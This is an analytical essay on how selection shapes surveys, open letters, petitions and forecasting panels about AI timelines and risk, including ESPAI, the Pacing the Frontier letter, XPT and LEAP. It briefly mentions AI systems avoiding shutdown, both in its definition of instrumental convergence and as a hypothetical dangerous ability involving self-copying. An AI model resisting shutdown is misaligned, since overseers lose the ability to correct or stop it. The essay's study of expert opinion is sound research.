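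AI companies hold the staff lists, so outsiders mostly hear from employees who come forward, like the 1,386 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. A forum proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested asking such employees whether they would join a conditional pledge to pause. People willing to risk their jobs over a pledge are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. If the companies agreed, an outside body could avoid this problem by collecting anonymous answers from a random sample of their staff.

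Even a perfect survey of AI laboratory staff could not show whether their answers reflect what they know or the kind of people who choose to work there. Many staff own shares that are worth more if AI succeeds, which may also affect their answers. Next year's sample will also exclude researchers who have since left, whether in alarm or because they thought the whole project was overhyped.

### Have safety researchers learned more, or did they arrive worried?

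Bensinger's respondents gave a mean probability of 40% and a median of 30% that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what their deployers intend. Asked about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research, they gave a mean of 30% and a median of 20%. AI authors in the 2023 ESPAI gave a mean of 16% and a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Bensinger's wording covers more outcomes than ESPAI's, since humanity could survive in reasonable comfort and still lose most of what the future might have held. However, few people would attribute the whole gap to wording.

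People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to apply to organisations like those Bensinger surveyed, and this selection alone could produce numbers like his. In the 2023 ESPAI, a little over 40% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the rest averaged about 2%, this group must have averaged about 35% to bring the overall mean to 16%. Safety organisations that hired at random from this group would therefore have staff whose mean estimate was in the range Bensinger found, even if nobody changed their estimate after joining.

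This calculation shows that safety researchers' high average is not evidence that they have learned anything, though they may have, because sorting ordinary researchers into careers by their existing opinions would yield the same figure. The sorting in the example is stricter than in real life, where some people with low estimates do work on safety, perhaps because they think even a 2% chance of such a disaster justifies a career spent trying to prevent it.

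Defenders reply that safety researchers have studied the question most. Field's survey gives this some support. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, even if their final goals are very different. The experts least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with such concepts. A researcher's dismissal of an argument counts for less if they don't know its central idea than if they know it and reject it.

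But people learn a field's vocabulary partly because they take the field seriously. Homeopaths know more homeopathic terms than doctors do, which doesn't show that doctors would accept homeopathy if they read more about it. Safety research, unlike homeopathy, has produced experiments that other researchers can repeat, but the statistical problem is the same. Field's questions covered concepts that circulate mainly among people who are worried. An equally fair quiz might cover the practical obstacles that make sceptics doubt that AI systems will become so capable, and the unconcerned might score higher on it.

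Studying a subject also improves judgement most when people find out that they were wrong, and no one has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's respondents had thought a great deal about AI risk, yet they spread their probability across different routes to catastrophe, including a single superintelligent system, a gradual loss of influence to many systems, and war. They also reported low confidence in their answers. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the field has no well-supported account of how the disaster would happen. A defender can answer that several separate routes make the total risk higher. Both readings are reasonable, and the survey can't show which is right because it asked people to assume that the catastrophe had happened.

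Any estimate also depends partly on questions outside technical expertise. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. The second group is making a prediction about politics. A safety researcher may know better than anyone how hard it is to control an AI system, but has no special expertise in whether governments will act in time, and the foreign policy experts in the CFR survey might well be better judges of that. Surveys would be more useful if they separated the two parts, for example by asking respondents to estimate the risk first under strict international controls and then under none.

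To tell learning from selection, someone could choose AI researchers at random from outside the safety field, pay them well to spend a few weeks studying the arguments for and against, and compare their estimates with those of an equally well-paid group that studied something else. If the first group's estimates rose towards those of safety researchers, that would support the view that study reveals the danger. If they stayed near 5%, selection would look like the better explanation. Sceptics and safety researchers would need to draw up the reading list together, because the outcome would depend on who wrote it.

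## Whom do opt-in canvassings, open letters and quoted predictions represent?

Opt-in canvassings, open letters and news stories that quote a few experts have no fixed list of people asked, so they represent only those who took part. They show that a view exists, who holds it and why. That can matter a great deal when those people run AI companies, but it doesn't show how common the view is among their colleagues.

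### The Elon and Pew canvassings

Elon University, in North Carolina, has canvassed technology experts about the future since 2005, often with the Pew Research Center. (Pew's 2025 comparison of AI experts with the US public was a separate project.) *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, documents the 52nd canvassing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the centre asked how AI would affect daily life and how people could adapt. It published the answers in April as a 376-page report on human resilience.

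The centre wrote to more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, critics of AI, philosophers, economists, government officials and graduate students. It had identified about half of them in earlier studies. A few came from its 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995, so they had already volunteered a forecast in public. The centre also encouraged invitees to share the link with anyone who might be interested.

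In all, 386 people answered at least part of the questionnaire, fewer than one for every ten invitations. The true response rate can't be calculated, because some of them may have got the link from a friend. Of the 269 who gave a location, 62% lived in North America. The essay writers include a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, several professional futurists, a pastoral counsellor and a documentary filmmaker. This breadth suits a report on resilience, about which a counsellor may know more than an engineer, but many of these "experts" are not experts in AI. About a quarter of the essay writers who answered a question about chatbots had used one to help them write.

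The organisers call the canvassing "non-scientific" and the sample "non-random", so the percentages describe only the respondents. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. People who expected this were probably also a majority of those invited, since otherwise they would have had to reply at more than four and a half times the rate of the others to reach 82%. But the centre chose whom to invite, and there is no census of technology experts to compare its list with. The Center Square's *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI* reports the 82% as what "a survey found", though it also describes the canvassing as nonscientific.

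The headline finding has weaker support. The press release, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), reports that the vast majority of expert respondents called on leaders to build a coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the multiple-choice questions with published results covered this, so the claim must come from the essays, which only 249 people wrote. The essay prompt included the question "What actions must we take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience?" Someone who thought no urgent action was necessary would have had to reject the question's premise, or would have had less reason to write an essay.

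A month after publishing that report, the centre used a very different method. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,505 US adults, carried out in May. Pollsters can check a sample like this against government statistics on the age, education and location of US adults, and reweight it if necessary. The poll can therefore be used to estimate how common a worry is in the whole country. For example, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. If the sample were purely random, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, whereas no margin of error can be calculated for the canvassing.

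In the poll, 16% of adults expected that AI would never significantly affect them, whereas only 1% of the canvassed experts thought it would never play a significantly larger role in society. These figures don't establish a gap between experts and the public, because the poll asked about people's own lives and the canvassing asked about society. A person who expects AI to transform society may still expect it not to affect them significantly. The two sources do support Rainie and Anderson's more modest comparison, that the public shares some of the experts' core concerns.

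### Letters that record only agreement

An open letter is a canvassing in which people can only register agreement. On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. Two nonprofits supported the letter, named in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* as Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The letter's site soon listed 1,171 signatories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

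Andrew Trask estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by dividing its signatures on the evening of 28 July by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The first four columns below show his results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last two columns show the level of support those signatures would imply if one in ten supporters, or one in four, had signed by then.

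| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Support, if 1 in 10 supporters signed | Support, if 1 in 4 signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 98% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 33% | 13% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 19% | 8% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 42% | 17% |

The 4% depends heavily on who was eligible. A same-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list includes a recruiter and a public-sector salesperson at Anthropic, a content producer at Meta and a security officer at Google Cloud. If everyone at Google and Meta could sign, the pool was well over 100,000 people and the share who signed was below about 1%. Among senior researchers, the share was probably much higher than 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and notes that far more than 4% of the biggest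 names signed.

The statement's site had no button for "no", so the other 96% cannot be counted as opponents. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the count at 1,273 on 30 July, and it later reached 1,386. More than 200 people who had not signed when the total stood at 1,171 therefore signed later. Others may never have seen the statement, or may have agreed with it but worried about their careers. Of the 1,134 signatories on the copied list, 267 had withheld their names, which suggests that signing publicly seemed risky or unpleasant to many supporters. Some employees may have refused to sign because they wanted a stronger text. Nate Soares, who does not work for an AI company, called this one "softpedaling". In the data, an employee who shared his view and refused to sign would look the same as one who thought the whole idea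 harmful.

A missing signature can be informative when the organization that didn't sign explains its position. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed another open letter that July, on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Three days later Anthropic published its position. It objected to some uses of such models but said it had never advocated banning them, so it would have been wrong to infer support for a ban from the missing signature.

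The differences between employers are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff signed at five times the rate of Google's. Anthropic's staff may be more worried about the pace of AI, since the company attracts people who are. They may also have found it easier to sign because their chief executive and several co-founders had signed and the company supported the statement. Company approval can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also endorsed the statement and had senior signatories, yet only about 3% of its staff signed.

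A signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believes about timelines or risk. Mowshowitz attributes the broad support partly to careful drafting. The organisers asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat of extinction. The signatories from OpenAI included Leo Gao, who said that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive; Vie McCoy, who said, "I'm not in favor of stopping"; and Dean Ball, who did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, was also on the July list.

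Fortune (2026) accurately described the request as one for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) went further, describing a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects that the pace of progress may soon require a slowdown. Axios cited remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as the signatures, but the signatures can't establish that consensus because many signatories had agreed only that governments should be ready.

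The statement is much better evidence that some of the people in charge of building these systems take the danger seriously, since a handful of named chief scientists is enough to show that. Signatories also left 76 public comments, some with reasons that outsiders can check. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A public list of names serves that purpose better than an anonymous survey, though it is a worse measure of opinion.

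### Rival petitions on climate and COVID-19

Campaigners in other fields have used signature counts to suggest that scientists were on their side. The Oregon Petition, which the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating in 1998, urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and said there was no convincing evidence that human emissions would cause catastrophic warming. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign. More than 31,000 Americans eventually did, about 0.3% of the more than ten million who had such a degree. Only 39 signatories gave climatology as their field.

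The petition therefore showed that thousands of people with science degrees rejected the case for the treaty, but not what climate scientists thought. Surveys of climate scientists have found that large majorities accept that human activity is warming the planet. The signatories may have disagreed with those majorities less than the campaign implied, because a person can accept human-caused warming but doubt that it will be catastrophic. The invitation was also slanted, with a covering letter by Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article laid out like one from the academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

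In October 2020, two groups of researchers published opposing statements on COVID-19 less than two weeks apart. The Great Barrington Declaration, written by three academics, proposed that people at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum called this idea a dangerous fallacy and supported restrictions until vaccines arrived. The declaration's organisers eventually counted over 60,000 scientists and medical practitioners as signatories, along with hundreds of thousands of members of the public. About 7,000 researchers and health professionals signed the memorandum.

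The ratio of the two figures, about nine to one in the declaration's favour, does not measure expert opinion. Signatories of the declaration described their own qualifications on an open web form, and journalists found obviously fake names such as "Dr Johnny Bananas" among them. The two campaigns also differed in publicity and reach. Millions of doctors and scientists signed neither statement, and neither offered a way to support some restrictions but not others. The lists did show that qualified people disagreed, and readers could compare their arguments, but only a survey with a defined population could have estimated how many experts were on each side.

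### Why early dates get more publicity

Individual predictions go through a similar filter, since someone has to want to state them and someone else has to want to publish them. AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons to expect the public to hear early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones. People tend to worry more about events that seem closer, so a researcher who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than one who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably prefer alarming claims. People are also more likely to announce opinions they think are unusual, though this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

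Another cause is the way collectors record predictions. In a bet, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor said none would. An early version of the collection of predictions that AI Impacts later analysed included Kurzweil's side as a forecast but not Kapor's. A collector who does this repeatedly will end up with early dates even if equally many people take each side.

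The same thing can happen even if the collector makes no error. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. If each expects it in the middle of a decade, the median date in print is 2025, while the median for all ten authors is 2050. A reader of all ten books would get a date 25 years too early, even though no author lied or exaggerated.

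The real effect seems to be smaller. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and put the effect at less than a decade for the median date, "at a very rough estimate". The comparison can't detect any bias that affects both kinds of source equally, such as optimists' tendency to join the field. It also dates from a time when most forecasts put human-level AI decades away. An error of eight years matters little if the published date is 2050, but a great deal if it is next year.

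### When "experts say"

In November 2026 the news site Defense One ran a headline reporting that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Defense One's sister site Nextgov republished the article, so a reader who saw both could easily have counted the same experts twice.

This headline is easy to agree with because of the words "may" and "as soon as". Suppose a hundred researchers each give superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. They could all honestly agree with the headline. They could also agree with a headline saying that experts think superintelligence will probably not arrive before the late 2030s, which would give readers a very different impression.

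Other forecasts from the same month show how much the choice of experts matters. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said all six of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They meant an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of this forecast coming true somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also included a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics". A journalist could have written an accurate "experts say" story from any of these opinions.

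The early forecasts were not independent. Lifland and colleagues said a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and Mowshowitz describes many others reconsidering their timelines in response. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. If that estimate is wrong, several experts who seem to confirm one another could all be wrong. People who read the report and kept their existing forecasts also had less to announce, so the published reactions probably exaggerate how far opinion moved.

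A burst of early predictions can also reflect new knowledge, in which case the reasons for the predictions are more useful than the number of people who repeat them. Lifland and colleagues were already known for predicting early dates, but even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. If the report is right, AI progress was faster than they had expected. Other researchers can test METR's estimate without finding out how many experts believe it.

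An earlier Gizmodo headline contrasted technology companies' promises of superintelligence with the view of "the average expert". It drew on LEAP, whose panel had given a scenario of very rapid AI progress a 23% chance. LEAP's organisers recruit the panel and publish the spread of its answers, so "average" at least refers to a calculation on a known group. But the organisers chose that group, and 23% is high enough that some of its members could also have appeared in a story about superintelligence arriving soon.

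Some expert arguments don't depend on when AGI will arrive. Fortune (2025) quoted the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who conceded that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic might be "quite optimistic" about how soon it would come. He still thought governments should plan for it, as they would if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. Readers can judge that argument on its merits, even if he is the only expert who makes it.

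## Who forecasts on platforms and paid panels, and how do their answers differ?

Forecasting tournaments, paid panels and prediction websites rely on people willing to forecast repeatedly. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. In spring 2026, superforecasters on another panel expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. These differences depend partly on how the forecasters came to take part, but also heavily on the questions they were asked.

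Superforecasters are chosen for past accuracy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of them finished a year in the top 2% of ACE, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Both contests were about geopolitics, mostly over months rather than decades, and all participants had volunteered.

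Expert panels recruit mainly by invitation, while anyone can register and post forecasts on the website Metaculus. People choose which questions to answer on Metaculus and which events to bet on in prediction markets, so different forecasts may come from different groups of people.

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and the 2026 dates from LEAP, both run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

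| Source | How people join | Pay | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, experts | Apply or accept an approach, then pass a screening | $2,000 to $10,000 | 51% dropped out |
| XPT, superforecasters | Past accuracy | Fees and prizes | 19% dropped out |
| LEAP, experts | Invitation or a colleague's recommendation | $2,000 a year, plus prizes | 23% fewer replies to the second survey than to the first |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Past accuracy, then invitation | $1,000 a year, plus prizes | 3.5% fewer replies to the third survey than to the second |
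| Metaculus | Anyone can register | Mostly points and rankings, some cash prizes | People stop visiting |
| Prediction markets | Anyone can open an account, where the law allows | Trading profits | People stop trading or run out of money |

### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, led the team that ran the XPT from June to October 2022. The team looked for experts partly through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. In the post, the team invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The post included endorsements from Will MacAskill,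 one of the founders of effective altruism, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research.

The organisers also approached universities, companies and existential risk groups, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Researchers who found the idea of extinction far-fetched would have had little reason to apply, because taking part meant working on it for at least 36 hours.

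The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cover all causes together. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
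| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The AI figure for superforecasters is the median of 88 people. In percentage points, superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about AI than about nuclear war, but the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. The gap may therefore have little to do with AI in particular. People may choose to study a danger because it worries them, or superforecasters may distrust predictions of extinction from any cause. The nuclear ratio is uncertain, though, because the tournament had only 12 nuclear experts.

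Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Knowing more about neural networks can't easily explain a higher estimate for nuclear war, so the pattern suggests that participants differed in general outlook. The people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed mostly about later developments, for which neither side had feedback to correct its forecasts.

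Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain part of the gap. In a follow-up question that assumed AGI or something similarly transformative by 2070, superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1%. That was still a third of the AI experts' original figure.

### Months of argument

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged the groups for a second round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

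The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2100, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They also paid for persuasive explanations. Participants who predicted the others best gave lower risk estimates themselves. They may have had better judgement, but people also find the majority easier to predict when their own opinion is close to it. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by almost three to one.

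According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts and superforecasters were supposed to converge, but they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Some participants later said that their motivation had faded by the time the two groups met, and that replies to comments often took more than a week. Half of the experts also dropped out. These problems made the tournament a weaker test of persuasion than its length implies.

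Dropouts could have changed the experts' results. A loss of 51% would leave about 39 of the 80, and the people most willing to keep debating extinction with strangers may be those who take it most seriously. Superforecasters were already used to spending their free time on such questions, which may be why fewer of them left.

The superforecasters' better record in past contests doesn't settle who was right about AI. The two groups also scored about equally on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

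### Choosing people because they disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, this time chosen for their opinions on AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The project could test why the two sides disagreed, but the participants' estimates can't show how common either view is.

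Over eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

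Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain the gap. Disbelief in powerful AI doesn't explain it either, since the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

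The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics were also less trusting of theoretical arguments with many steps. People may hold such assumptions long before they read about AI, and the assumptions could affect whether they go into AI safety or forecasting. Selection could then produce much of the gap between the two groups even if both were well informed. The concerned experts may also have understood something that 80 hours of reading couldn't teach.

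Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was METR or a similar organisation finding that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Someone who quotes only the figures for 2100 could easily mistake a disagreement about timing for one about whether AI is dangerous at all.

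The organisers also wondered whether the two groups differed in personality. Sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which suggests they were more conscientious, and early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to unusual ideas. Both traits could affect who volunteers, though neither makes a forecast right or wrong. Giving a personality test to participants and to people who declined to take part would help show how much of the disagreement comes from recruitment.

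### An experiment with the prompt

The XPT's organisers also ran the experiment in which examples of rare events and a "1 in X" format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 5% with the usual percentage format and 1 in 15 million with the new prompt. Yarrow Bouchard calculates in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the second estimate is 750,000 times smaller.

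The new prompt changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. People may use 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely", or seeing a list of very rare events may lead them to give lower numbers. Either way, a person who answers in percentages may not mean the number literally.

Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT answered questions in the same form, so wording can explain the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other. It might have, because superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. Wording that raised the experts' answers eight times as much as the superforecasters' could have produced the whole gap. The background notes on AI may also have influenced participants, since they listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. A member of the institute's staff expected the prompt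 to matter less to tournament participants than to the public, but the experiment had tested only the public. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

### Who sits on LEAP?

LEAP's organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They drew up lists of computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. When too few people joined, they extended the lists.

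| Field | People on the extended list | Joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Invitees had presumably recommended the other 59. Referrals can bring in qualified people the lists missed but can also fill a panel with friends who think alike. LEAP reduced that risk by requiring each candidate to meet the criteria of another category or have enough academic citations.

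Of the 67 superforecasters invited, 60 (about 90%) took part, so refusals can't have distorted their answers much, though they could have distorted the experts' answers a lot. The superforecasters earn half as much per survey as the experts ($83 against $167) but spend about twice as long on it (a median of 90 minutes against 44). They seem to enjoy forecasting more, or at least to take it more seriously.

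Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who joined with everyone on the original lists. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to join as other invitees. The researchers deliberately defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked mainly on AI safety. Critics and defenders of ESPAI could only guess at the equivalent ratio for that survey. It may be smaller than the one measured here, because answering a single 15-minute survey is a smaller commitment than agreeing to one every month.

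Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of LEAP's invitees but only 8% of its respondents, so they joined at about 40% of the rate of other invitees. LEAP therefore underrepresents them, as surveys of published authors do, even though its organisers set out to invite them.

Reweighting the panel to match the original lists, so that people with effective altruist ties counted for less and laboratory staff for more, hardly changed the main results. This offers limited reassurance, because cutting a group's share from 28% to 14% moves an average by 14% of the difference between that group and the others. Even a ten-point difference would move it by only 1.4 points. Reweighting also can't show whether the laboratory staff who declined think like the few who joined.

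People in the four fields gave similar forecasts. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between fields, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Each field had 68 to 119 people, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. But for questions of this kind, including more economists and fewer computer scientists would probably not have changed the results much.

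### AGI by majority vote

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance.

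LEAP then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The unconditional dates are later. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that probability falling by 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put three-quarters of their conditional probability before 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but anyone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 should mention the condition.

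Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. LEAP's superforecasters gave about twice that chance to a panel voting by 2047 that AGI exists. The people and the questions differ, but nearly four years of AI progress probably account for much of the increase. Only five AI experts answered the XPT question about Bostrom, so their median of 46% by 2050 is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

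LEAP's organisers chose a vote because it produces a definite result to score forecasts against, but that result depends partly on who is on the panel. Suppose 135 of 300 panellists think AGI exists and 165 do not. If 31 of the doubters leave because they are tired of the subject, a majority of 135 to 134 will say AGI exists, even though AI has not changed. A panellist forecasting for 2050 has to guess who will be on the panel by then and whether it will still meet, since the organisers have committed only to at least three years of surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes AGI in a footnote as beating the top human performance on most non-physical tasks, which is stricter than beating the 90th percentile. Voters who remember different definitions could vote differently about the same machine.

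Forecasts about a benchmark avoid this problem. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When asked how long a task AI would be able to do at that success rate by the end of 2026, all three groups gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

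In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did, but here they gave earlier dates than experts. Both results came from the same recruitment, so treating superforecasters as natural sceptics about AI is risky, although Todd found that they had underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts had.

Their answers on risk also vary with the kind of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. People who consider extinction very unlikely can still give smaller disasters a higher probability than other groups do.

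*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' median forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The median for 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two groups that agree on how dangerous powerful AI is could therefore give quite different risk estimates because they disagree about timelines.

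### Who stays?

A panel loses members over time, but its organisers know what those members used to think. This is a large advantage over an email survey, which most of the people invited never answer.

In total, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both LEAP's first and eighth surveys. They were at least 66% of those who took the first, because the two groups had only 399 members during the first three surveys. On the ten-level scale of AI's importance in 2040, the superforecasters among them moved from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise of 0.20, which halved the gap between the two groups. Members of the public who took both surveys moved by only 0.07.

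About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered them by more than a point. The small rise in the average is therefore the net result of larger movements in both directions, and it could be sensitive to who left. If a third of the experts had left and had not changed their forecasts, the rise for the original group would be 0.13 instead of 0.20. The rise would disappear only if those leavers had lowered their forecasts by about 0.4 on average. That seems unlikely, though some of them might have lost interest in AI because it had disappointed them.

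The institute could test for this by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. Similar answers would not prove that the two groups' views later changed in the same way, but different answers would be a clear warning.

### The three-scenario question

LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and journalists repeated it.

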